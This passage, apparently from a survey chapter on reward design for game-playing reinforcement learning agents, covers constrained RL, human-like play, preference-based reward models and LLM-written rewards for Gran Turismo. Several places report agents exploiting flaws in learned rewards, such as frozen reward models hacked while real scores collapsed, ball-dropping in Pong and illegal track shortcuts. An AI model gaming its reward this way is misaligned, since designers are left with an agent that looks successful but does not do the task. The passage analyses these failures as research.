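A cost that varies a lot between attempts therefore has more weight than its multiplier alone would give it. Raising one multiplier also changes $\sigma_S$, which changes the weight of the reward and the other costs. Normalising the reward and each cost separately before combining them fixes this.

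The researchers tested both versions on a 10×10 grid where a fifth of the tiles were lava and the agent had to recharge a battery. Lava and low battery each had a limit of 1 per cent. When the agent trained on the combined number, both rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate normalisation, training was more stable across five runs, and the rates rose towards the limits as the multipliers fell. A limit is supposed to give the agent some leeway to do its task, so an agent that doesn't use that leeway is not following the specification, though a designer may be happy with less lava than the limit allows.

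Results were more mixed in a simulated driving test. The starting model, trained to imitate human driving, stayed within the drivable area 79 per cent of the time in the first stage of testing. After constrained training with separate normalisation, this rose to 93 per cent, a clear improvement but still short of the required 99 per cent. Progress along the route fell from 0.84 to 0.80. Constrained PPO did slightly better overall in the harder second stage, so the new method's benefit is partly that it doesn't need a second network to estimate values.

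Girgis and colleagues also tested a stricter approach by training a GRPO agent whose reward dropped to zero whenever it broke any of the main driving rules. It scored 0.612 overall, below the 0.651 of the model it started from, while the agent trained with limits scored 0.774. A reward of zero for every violation gives a mildly bad drive and a terrible one the same score, so the agent has little to learn from.

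### Limits on immorality in text games

In *Ethics in Action*, Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) trained SAC agents with a Lagrange multiplier in several Jiminy Cricket text adventures. The cost was 1 for an action labelled immoral and 0 otherwise. In Zork I, for instance, dropping a bird's nest from a tree counted as a minor harm to others.

When an agent was choosing an action, an earlier method by Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the score of any action judged immoral, which took only the next action into account. Li and colleagues instead trained a second network to estimate the immorality that would follow from each action, as a Q-function does for future reward. An agent can then accept a small wrong now if the alternatives lead to worse ones.

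The constrained agent behaved much less immorally than an unconstrained one, but results varied by game. In Suspect, it reached the same score with less immorality. In Zork I and Witness, the unconstrained agent could score higher but took more immoral actions. Each result comes from three runs.

The paper also argues that an adjustable multiplier is less sensitive than a fixed penalty to the value the designer picks. Immorality differed noticeably between fixed penalties of 5 and 10, and less between multipliers that started at those values. It is doubtful that the adjustment explains this. The multiplier's step size was 0.0001 and training lasted at most 15,000 steps, so if the estimated cost had exceeded its limit by 1 on average, the multiplier would have risen by only 1.5 in total. Unless the estimated costs were much larger, the two agents' multipliers remained quite different to the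 end. The look-ahead estimate or the change of learning algorithm might explain the result just as well.

Another version adjusted the step size during training. It reduced immorality in Witness from both starting values, but in Moonmist only when the starting value was 10.

These agents trained directly on the benchmark's human labels, which Hendrycks and colleagues had intended for evaluation only. The results therefore show that an agent can learn to avoid labelled actions when it is given the label for each one, but not that it would avoid harms the labels miss.

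### A floor for the score

A designer may know that a behaviour is unwelcome but not how much of it the task requires. *Towards Human-Like RL* (Ho, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in agents for 3D games that constantly shook from side to side and spun on the spot. Both movements are good ways to search for targets and require no effort from a program, but human players find them unsettling to watch. Some shaking is necessary in Banana Collector, where the agent gains a point for each yellow banana and loses one for each blue banana, so a limit set too low could ruin the agent's play.

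They therefore swapped the two halves of the problem. The agent minimises the unwelcome behaviour, subject to a floor on its score:

$$\min_{\pi} J_C(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_R(\pi) \ge V_{\text{th}}$$

The suggested floor $V_{\text{th}}$ is 80 per cent of the best score an unsteered agent has reached. The designer can get this number from one ordinary training run.

The shaking cost is the number of direction reversals in the last eight horizontal actions, divided by seven, the maximum possible. The sequence left, none, right, right, left, none, none, right has three reversals, so its cost is 3/7. The spinning cost is 1 each time the agent turns a full circle.

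In the main version of the method, called ABC-RL, the penalty weight depends on the agent's average score over its last ten episodes:

$$\Lambda = \frac{W}{1 + e^{-(V_{\text{avg}} - V_{\text{th}})/h}}$$

While the score is far below the floor, the weight is close to zero and the agent can learn in any way that works. The weight reaches half its maximum $W$ at the floor and approaches $W$ as the score rises further. The constant $h$ sets how sharply the weight rises. A second version follows the Lagrangian more closely.

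In Banana Collector, both versions scored slightly below the unsteered agent but shook far less and hardly spun. An agent with a constant penalty weight of 1 scored clearly lowest. It almost stopped shaking but spun about as much as the unsteered agent, because the shaking penalty dominated its reward. Ho and colleagues also recorded 80 games by eight people. All the agents outscored the people, and the Lagrangian version shook about as much as the people did. The researchers did not ask anyone whether the agents looked human, so the evidence covers only shaking and spinning.

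Results from four games in DMLab-30, a set of first-person 3D games from DeepMind, were mostly similar. In laser tag, even the unsteered agent had nearly stopped shaking and spinning by the end of training, so there was little left for the penalty to reduce.

The exception was a game in which the agent must look around to find a hidden platform. When the agent scored well, the penalty weight rose and discouraged it from looking around, so it stopped finding the platform. Its score fluctuated and stayed below the unsteered agent's. A score floor does not help much when the agent needs the unwanted behaviour to score.

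### Staying close to human play

Hundreds of habits may separate an agent from a person, and listing them one at a time is slow. Another approach is to learn a policy from records of human games and keep the agent close to it. This also helps in games that involve cooperation. An agent that trains only against copies of itself can settle on conventions that no human follows, and then it cannot work with people no matter how long it trains.

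The board game Diplomacy is a standard test of this problem. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. All players reveal their moves at once, and they usually need to support each other's units to succeed. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. The agent DORA, trained without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

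Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added a penalty for departing from human play:

$$\mathcal{U}(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

Here $u$ is the expected game result and $\tau$ is the anchor policy, a network trained to imitate people. The last term is the same divergence as in IncentRL, between the agent's move probabilities and the anchor's. This term is a penalty with a fixed weight $\lambda$, but it has a similar effect to a limit on the agent's distance from human play. If such a limit were set explicitly, the limit's multiplier would replace $\lambda$.

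If $Q(a)$ is the value of a move, the best policy for this combined objective is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent, but B is worth 0.1 more. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent chooses B 11 per cent of the time, almost as people do. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it chooses B 23 per cent of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ more than 99.9 per cent. If the human policy gives a move zero probability, the agent never chooses it, whatever the value of $\lambda$. That would rule out many bizarre exploits, but also good moves that people never thought of.

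An agent can stay close to human play without becoming weaker. In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues combined a network trained to imitate people with a search that looks ahead but stays near the network's choices. The combination correctly predicted 54.3 per cent of moves by chess players rated about 1900, compared with 53.2 per cent for the network alone. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. With some settings, the combination also won more than 90 per cent of games against the network alone. Good human players plan ahead, so an agent that plans a little resembles them more than one that only imitates. When the pull towards human play was too weak, the combination predicted human moves less accurately than the network alone.

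Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used the penalty throughout training to produce an agent called Diplodocus. When planning, it treats each player as drawn from a range of types, from very human-like to nearly free of the penalty. Diplodocus itself plays with a very low $\lambda$ of 0.0001 after the first turn. At that setting, an advantage of 0.001 makes it choose move B in the example almost every time. The penalty therefore mainly makes the agent's predictions of other players realistic, and does little to restrict its own choices.

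The researchers ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people did not know which player was the agent. Scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, so an average player gets about 14 per cent.

| Agent (50 games each) | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
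| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

High and Low differ in the range of penalties used in training. BRBot learned to play as well as possible against the imitation network, on the assumption that the other players were no stronger than that network. The ranks use Elo ratings, which account for opponents' strength, and include only players with at least five games.

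The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large, which supports the case for human data. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is within the margin of error, as is Diplodocus's lead over the best people. The difference between the two agents was clearer in tests against a mixed group of other programs, where Diplodocus scored 28 to 29 per cent and BRBot 18, each with an error of about one point. Three experts reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

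Starting from human play was not enough on its own. Another agent, DNVI, began training with the imitation network but had no penalty for departing from that network's moves. It drifted away from human moves during training and did far worse than Diplodocus-High against human-like opponents.

A single $\lambda$ applies the same weight in every situation, although people agree much more in some than in others. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) addresses this for robots that learn while a person occasionally takes over. It limits how far the robot may depart from the person's actions, with a separate multiplier for each state. The limit is proportional to how much the person's actions vary, so the robot must follow the person more closely where the person is more consistent.

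## Learning the reward from people's preferences

Most of the methods so far need a program that can recognise the behaviour in question, and the Diplomacy agents needed records of human play. A designer who has neither can still use people's judgement of the agent's play. Anyone who watched the CoastRunners boat circling in its lagoon could see that it was not racing. In preference learning, people compare short clips of the agent's play, a neural network called a reward model learns from their answers to predict reward, and the agent trains on the predicted reward.

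In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made learning a reward from people's preferences practical for agents that use large neural networks. In one demonstration, they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to write a reward function for. The robot learned from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

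### From comparisons to rewards

Training repeats a loop of four steps:

1. The agent plays, and software cuts short clips from its play.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The reward model updates to fit the answers collected so far.
4. The agent trains on the predicted rewards with an ordinary algorithm, and its new play supplies the next clips.

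Step 3 needs a rule that links rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings used in chess. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the predicted rewards added up over each clip. The probability that the judge prefers the first clip is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

If the predicted rewards are 2.0 and 1.0, this probability is 73 per cent. Training minimises the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's answer. The loss is 0.31 if the judge picks the first clip and 1.31 if the judge picks the second. A tie counts as half an answer for each clip, which gives a loss of 0.81. The model can reduce this to 0.69 by predicting equal rewards. The software discards pairs marked "can't tell".

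The predicted preference depends only on the difference $R_1 - R_2$, so comparisons do not fix the level of the reward. Adding 1 to the reward for every step does not change the predictions when the clips are equally long, but it would give an agent a reason to prolong its episodes. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to average zero. In their Atari experiments they also hid the end of each game from the agent, because ending an episode when the agent dies reveals part of the task. Hiding the end also removed any reason to prolong an episode.

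Judges also sometimes press the wrong key. If the model predicts a gap of 10 points and the judge picks the other clip, the loss is 10, so one mistake could distort the model badly. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that judges answer at random 10 per cent of the time and replaced $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$, which limits the loss from any single answer to about 3.

### Seven Atari games

The main game experiments used seven Atari games, with the on-screen score blacked out. Contractors played each game for five minutes, then compared clips of 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. Their instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore anything outside it. They gave about 5,500 answers per game, which took roughly five hours and covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience.

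Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with a simulated judge, a program that always picks the clip with the higher game score, and compared these agents with ones trained directly on the score.

| Game | Agent with a simulated judge, compared with one trained on the score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, even with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Q*bert | Close in the end, but slower to learn |
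| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never as good, though it improved substantially |
| Enduro | Both had trouble learning to pass other cars |

In most games, agents trained with human judges did as well as or slightly worse than those trained with the simulated judge. Their results were often similar to those of agents trained with 40 per cent fewer labels from the simulated judge. In Q*bert, the agent trained with human judges never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Small differences mean little because each result with human judges comes from a single run.

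In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback outperformed the same algorithm trained on the game score, though DQN reached comparable results from the score alone. The score rewards passing other cars, which an agent that drives at random hardly ever does. The judges tended to prefer any progress towards passing, so the reward model gave the agent something to learn from much earlier. In effect, their preferences acted as a shaping reward that nobody had to write.

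The researchers then trained an agent in Enduro to drive level with the other cars, a behaviour that the score does not describe. After about 1,300 comparisons, the agent stayed almost exactly even with them for much of the episode, though changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

### Adding demonstrations

An agent learns little from comparisons if it never does anything worth preferring. In a game with sparse rewards, two clips of random play usually contain no reward. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) therefore first trained the agent to imitate an expert game tester, then improved it with up to 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps. In most of the experiments, a simulated judge made the comparisons.

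The table shows average scores in nine games. In these runs, the software also created some labels automatically by pairing early clips of the agent with clips of the expert and marking the expert's clip as better.

| Game | Agent trained on the learned reward | Same algorithm trained on the game score | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
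| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

The learned reward did better than the score in two games and worse in seven, which is respectable given that the labels covered at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps. Ibarz and colleagues call the agents superhuman at Pong and Enduro, but the human expert was not very good at Pong, losing by an average of eight points.

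The large gap in Seaquest has two likely causes. First, the player commands a submarine that must surface for air, and the agent never learned to surface because the extra time it could spend shooting outweighed the small penalty for ending a game. Second, comparisons convey little about the size of a difference, since a judge who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 to 10. The model can learn how much better one event is than another only from chains of comparisons with events in between.

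Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, and without them the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. They hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert was a weak player. Combining demonstrations with comparisons worked better than imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games, even with only about 1,100 labels.

Human judges gave clearly worse results than the simulated judge in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because they tried to help. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge marked down clips in which the character died, although the score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. This resembles the soccer agent that learned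 to stay beside the ball, although here the reward for touching the ball came from the judge's preferences rather than a hand-written bonus.

### When the reward model stops learning

The loop keeps collecting new clips because the agent's play changes. When Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on clips from the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. These agents played extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots. An agent new to Pong loses many points and wins few, so the reward model probably learned from the early clips that missing the ball is bad but very little about winning a point.

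Ibarz and colleagues tested a reward model trained on much more data. They took the model from their most successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not work significantly better in any game than learning from a model that was still changing, although a frozen model might be expected to be easier to learn from. It worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agents exploited flaws in the reward model, and their predicted reward rose while their real score collapsed.

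The frozen reward models had been fully trained, but only alongside one agent. A different agent can reach situations that the first never did, where the model's predictions are unreliable. Reusing even a good reward model without collecting new comparisons is therefore risky.

If feedback continues during training, the judge can mark down an exploit once it becomes common in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues still saw scores drop temporarily while predicted reward rose, but they saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. Continued feedback protects against an exploit only if the judge dislikes it. In Pong, the human judge gave feedback throughout training, but the agent was still rewarded for easy hits because the judge preferred clips with hits in them.

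### What to ask, and how often

It seems sensible to ask people about the pairs of clips that are hardest for the reward model to predict. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of people's answers, generated ten times as many pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most. A pair for which the models predict a 90, 50 and 20 per cent chance that the first clip wins is a better candidate than one for which all three predict 70 per cent.

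Choosing the questions on which the reward models disagree most made some tasks worse in practice, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than choosing at random. One survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), suggests asking the question with the highest expected information gain rather than the most disagreement, but calls this an important research challenge. Random choice is a reasonable default because it is simple and needs only one reward model.

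People need a moment to understand what is happening in a clip, so very short clips waste their time, while each extra second of a long clip adds less information. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which judging time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. They asked people to compare clips rather than score them, because the comparisons were more consistent. In simulated robotics, a model trained on comparisons also worked much better than one trained on exact reward totals, but in Atari neither was consistently better.

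Based on the two Atari studies, a few thousand labels per game is a starting point. Both studies collected 500 labels before training and then asked for them less and less often, at half the initial rate after 5 million steps and a tenth after 45 million. This schedule gives the agent a usable reward early on and leaves some labels for the new situations it meets later. More labels helped most in the games that also depended on demonstrations, such as Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

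Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage, compared with \$25 for computing. Money is perhaps less of an obstacle than having people available throughout training. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) raises this objection and learns rewards from existing demonstrations instead. Other researchers use a language or vision model to make the comparisons.

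Ties carry useful information as long as they are not too common. The human judges in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of pairs. Errors at that rate had little effect in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge. When informative pairs are rare, a few wrong labels make up a larger share of what the model has to learn from.

### The trajectory alignment coefficient

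Comparisons can also test a reward function that a designer has written by hand. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how often the function agrees with people about which of two trajectories is better. Without ties, it is

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

A function that agrees with people on 80 of 100 pairs and disagrees on 20 has a coefficient of 0.6. Complete agreement gives 1, and complete disagreement gives −1. The full definition in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses a statistic called Kendall's tau-b to handle ties:

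$$\text{TAC} = \frac{A - D}{\sqrt{(A + D + X)(A + D + Y)}}$$

Here $A$ and $D$ count agreements and disagreements, $X$ counts pairs that only the reward function ties, and $Y$ counts pairs that only the people tie. With 75 agreements, 15 disagreements and 10 pairs that only the reward function ties, the result is 0.63.

A computer can work this out in moments, without training an agent. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. All 11 could watch 15 pairs of clips, see an expert's preferences between them, and see the total reward their weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient after every change.

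Agents trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. In the group without the coefficient, four people's agents never landed on the pad and one person's nearly always did. The six with the coefficient also reported about 30 per cent less mental workload.

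The individual results also show that the coefficient is an imperfect guide. All three rewards with coefficients below 0.5 produced agents that never landed on the pad, but for rewards above 0.6, success ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The game's default reward had a coefficient of only 0.62, yet agents trained on it succeeded every time. So a low coefficient is a good reason to reject a reward, but a high one is fairly weak evidence that an agent will behave well. The coefficient does not measure the size of the differences in reward, and it covers only behaviour that appears in the clips.

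The participants still changed their weights more than 40 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. Their loss, Soft-TAC, replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with

$$L = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k \tanh\big(R_1^{(k)} - R_2^{(k)}\big)$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if the judge preferred the first clip in pair $k$ and −1 otherwise. The main difference is in how the two losses treat answers that contradict a confident prediction. Suppose the model puts the rejected clip 5 points ahead. The slope of the loss, which sets how hard training pushes to correct the prediction, is 0.99 for Bradley–Terry and about 0.0002 for Soft-TAC. Soft-TAC has almost given up on that pair, which is helpful if the label is wrong and unhelpful if the model is.

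Muslimani and colleagues prove that wrong labels do not change which reward function is best under Soft-TAC if each label is more likely to be right than wrong and some reward function fits all the correct labels. The proof applies only in the limit where the tanh curve becomes a sudden step, so it does not cover the experiments, which used the smooth curve above.

In Lunar Lander, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for those trained on Bradley–Terry rewards, but the difference was not statistically significant. In two robotics tasks, the two groups of agents also performed similarly, and both did far worse than agents trained on the true reward.

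### Driving styles in Gran Turismo 7

The same researchers tried the method in Gran Turismo 7, a successor to the game that Sophy raced in. They kept most of the reward fixed and learned only the weights relevant to each style. All the training data came from the Sarthe track and 19 cars, but the agents then had to drive all 552 cars in the game.

For fast driving, software made the comparisons without a human judge. The game's built-in drivers recorded 56 solo runs, and in each of 1,429 comparisons the software labeled the run with the shorter lap time as preferred. The only weight to learn was the one on progress along the track.

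| Fast driving | Default reward | Bradley–Terry | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on progress | 1.0 | 0.5 | about 7 |
| Average best lap (seconds) | 276.0 | 277.7 | 270.7 |
| Cars that failed to finish a lap in time | 5.0 | 11.0 | 1.2 |

Soft-TAC was clearly better here, but the preferences don't show why the weight should be 7. The two learned rewards ranked the runs almost equally well, with coefficients of 0.97 and 0.965. The difference came from how each loss handled a few pairs that the model could not fit. A designer might have achieved much the same result by raising the default weight by hand.

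To provide examples of aggressive and timid driving, an agent with an adjustable style drove 79 races. Experts watched videos of the races and, without seeing any statistics, ranked the videos within small groups from most aggressive to most timid. The reward model learned weights for overtaking and collisions from the resulting 118 comparisons. In the test, each agent started last, behind 19 built-in opponents, and raced three laps.

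| Average per race | Default | Bradley–Terry | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive:** collisions | 9.3 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Times off the track | 3.7 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| Overtaking attempts | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Final place (0 is first, 19 is last) | 16.0 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| **Timid:** collisions | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Times off the track | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Overtaking attempts | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
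| Final place | 17.0 | 17.5 | 18.2 |

The two Soft-TAC agents drove very differently. The aggressive reward raised the overtaking weight from 0.5 to about 2.8 and almost removed the collision penalty. The timid reward dropped the overtaking term and raised the collision penalty from 0.5 to about 2.4. The aggressive agent made more contact than the default agent, but it did not attempt more overtakes or finish in a better position.

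The default figures differ between the two halves of the table because the researchers chose which saved policies to test according to the style they wanted. Even with an unchanged reward, picking aggressive policies gave more than twice as many collisions as picking timid ones. The researchers applied the same selection to every method, so the comparison within each half is fair. But part of the contrast between styles comes from this selection rather than the learned reward.

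The timid reward models also fitted their own data badly. Their coefficients were between −0.24 and −0.27, so they contradicted the experts' preferences more often than they matched them. One possible reason is that the software did not allow negative weights, and the overtaking weight had stopped at zero. The agents still drove timidly, as expected with a heavy collision penalty and no reward for overtaking. The experiment is good evidence that these two weights can control driving style, but poor evidence that the timid models had learned what the experts meant.

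### Causal confusion

A reward model can also fit people's answers very well and still be wrong. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the clips. They used three simulated robotics tasks, and a simulated judge supplied 52,326 comparisons for each.

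| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the clips showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. If the spoon's position is 10 when it is well in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 behind the head, the correct reward falls with distance from 0 in either direction. A model that gives more reward for lower numbers ranks every approach from the front correctly, but it gives the most reward when the spoon is behind the head. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

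The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Speed was slightly correlated with reward in the clips, and spinning let the robot move far faster than in any of the model's training data.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is always on the right, so agents may learn to run right instead of collecting it. The CoinRun agents learn the wrong goal from a correct training reward. In the causal confusion that Tien and colleagues describe, the reward itself is wrong, so even an agent that maximises it perfectly will misbehave.

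Irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, made the confusion worse by giving the model more chances to find a false pattern, and removing them greatly improved the robot's performance. Errors by the judge also made it worse, even when the model's accuracy didn't drop. Some models trained on noisy answers were at least as accurate on new pairs as those trained on perfect answers, but produced far worse robots. Missing information did even more harm. When the reward model for the feeding task could not see the food, success fell from 97 to 4 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

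Accuracy on new pairs says little here because those pairs come from the same kind of play as the training clips. Tien and colleagues used other checks that a game designer could copy:

- Score the trained agent and a known good player with the learned reward. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failed robot than for the successful one (45.0 against 3.4 in the reaching task). The robot had therefore learned its reward properly, and the reward was at fault.
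- Measure how much the predicted reward changes when each input changes slightly. This revealed that the reaching model rewarded speed.
- Compare the situations the agent reaches with those in the training clips. The confused models drew the robots into situations they had never seen.

Tien and colleagues tried to fix this by penalising the agent for leaving familiar situations, but performance got even worse because the penalty gave the agent something else to exploit. Collecting new comparisons from the agent's own play looks more promising and is consistent with the Atari results with frozen models. It would not help with the missing food, however, because more comparisons cannot teach a model about something missing from its input.

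### Sparse feedback in text adventures

Human feedback is well suited to teaching moral behaviour because people disagree about what is moral, as the disputed labels in the Jiminy Cricket text adventures showed. *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposed HuMAL, an algorithm that learns one person's values from a small amount of feedback while the agent plays.

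HuMAL follows earlier work on the same games. In *Stay Moral and Explore*, an agent alternates between learning the task and learning moral behaviour. It selects some of its own past trajectories and imitates them with an objective that also takes morality into account. When it acts, it combines a task policy with a separate moral policy, so the game's reward does not have to represent both aims.

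Shi and colleagues tested HuMAL with simulated and real human feedback. They report that a little feedback improved task performance and reduced immoral behaviour in a variety of games, and that the method adapted to different personal values. The gains in both performance and behaviour are encouraging, but the benchmark is less suited to testing whether the method adapts to personal values. Its Immorality score reflects the values of the people who labelled the games, so an agent that accurately learned someone else's values could score worse.

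## Using language and vision models to write and judge rewards

Preference learning takes up people's time throughout training, and a hand-written reward needs an expert to choose its terms and weights. Large language models can do part of either job, as can vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. A model can write the reward function as code, adjust the weights of a hand-written reward, or judge how an agent plays. The first two uses produce a formula that a designer can read and correct. In the third, the model's judgements are usually used to train a reward model, which is as hard to inspect as one trained on human judgements.

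### Writing a reward for Gran Turismo

Sony AI's researchers and game designers spent countless hours writing Sophy's reward by hand, according to GTPlanet's *ChatGPT Could Teach the Next Gran Turismo Sophy How to Race* (2026). Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried to replace that work with a single sentence. Their system received the goal "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", which they kept vague so that it would not hint at a good reward. It then went through four rounds of the same steps:

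1. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the goal and a commented list of the data that the game provides. It describes a set of reward terms in English, then writes them as Python code with a weight for each. It does this ten times independently, and rewrites any code that fails to run.
2. A filter ranks the ten rewards by their trajectory alignment coefficient on the comparisons from earlier rounds and keeps the top five.
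3. Five agents train, one on each reward, for a fifth of the length of a full Sophy training run.
4. GPT-4.1, which can process images, compares all ten pairs of agents. A Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a ranking.
5. A person watches the top agent and comments on its driving. The next prompt to GPT-4o includes this comment, the agent's reward code and a record of how much each term paid during training.

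After the last round, the winning reward trains a new agent for the full length.

A recorded race lasts 10 to 30 minutes, which is too long for GPT-4.1 to process at once, so the system takes only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter, and cuts that into 15-second clips. GPT-4.1 receives matching clips from two agents, along with the game's numerical data, and describes both. A language model then reads all the descriptions and picks the better agent. Ma and colleagues found it important to present the clips in pairs, because a description can be somewhat inaccurate and still show which agent drove better.

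### The conduct thresholds

Sony normally relies on expert judges to assess sportsmanship. For this experiment, Ma and colleagues instead measured the total time an agent spent touching other cars and the total time it spent off the track. They added the second measure after seeing some agents gain places through illegal shortcuts.

To set the limits, the researchers trained Sophy with five random seeds and took the highest value of each measure among the five. They then entered each new agent in four-lap races, starting last behind 19 built-in drivers. An agent that exceeded the limits counted as finishing last, regardless of its actual position. This prevents an agent from using a better finishing position to make up for collisions, which a weighted score would allow. Because the limits come from Sophy, they also reflect driving that Sony already accepts.

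Ma and colleagues point out that the comparison favours Sophy because it passes these limits by construction. Contact time doesn't show who caused a collision, and neither measure detects an agent that blocks opponents without touching them. The researchers ran 100 races per agent but kept only the middle half by performance. This makes the averages steadier but could hide an occasional disastrous race, which is what a studio would most want to know about before releasing an agent to players.

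They ran the full system ten times, along with two simpler versions. One wrote a single reward per round and trained on it, using human comments but no filter or judge, much like the earlier method Text2Reward. The other replaced the human comments with a summary written by a language model.

| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comment | Sophy | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
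| Runs that met the conduct limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Runs that placed better than Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Best agent's average distance to the first car (metres) | 243 | 269 | 320 | 318 | 549 |

The human expert had played the series for more than 25 years and regularly ranked in the top 5 per cent of players.

The clearest result is that valid runs fell from ten to three without human comments, a drop that would be very unlikely to occur by chance (p ≈ 0.003, Fisher's exact test). The language model's summaries described the driving but, as instructed, did not say whether it was good or bad. One of the researchers provided the comments, so they may have been more useful than those of a designer who knows less about racing or reward design.

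The evidence on speed is weaker. The difference between three runs beating Sophy and only one beating it could easily be luck, and a single run of the full system would more likely than not produce an agent that placed no better than Sophy. Matching a reward that experts had refined over years is still impressive, although GPT-4o may have had help from its training data, which could have included Wurman and colleagues' 2022 description of the original Sophy reward.

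The same system produced an agent that races in reverse and one that drifts as much as possible, each from a one-sentence goal and a single run. People judged that both agents met their goals, but Ma and colleagues give no measurements and do not claim that the driving was optimal. GTPlanet describes the work as research, not a product announcement.

### How good were the judge and the filter?

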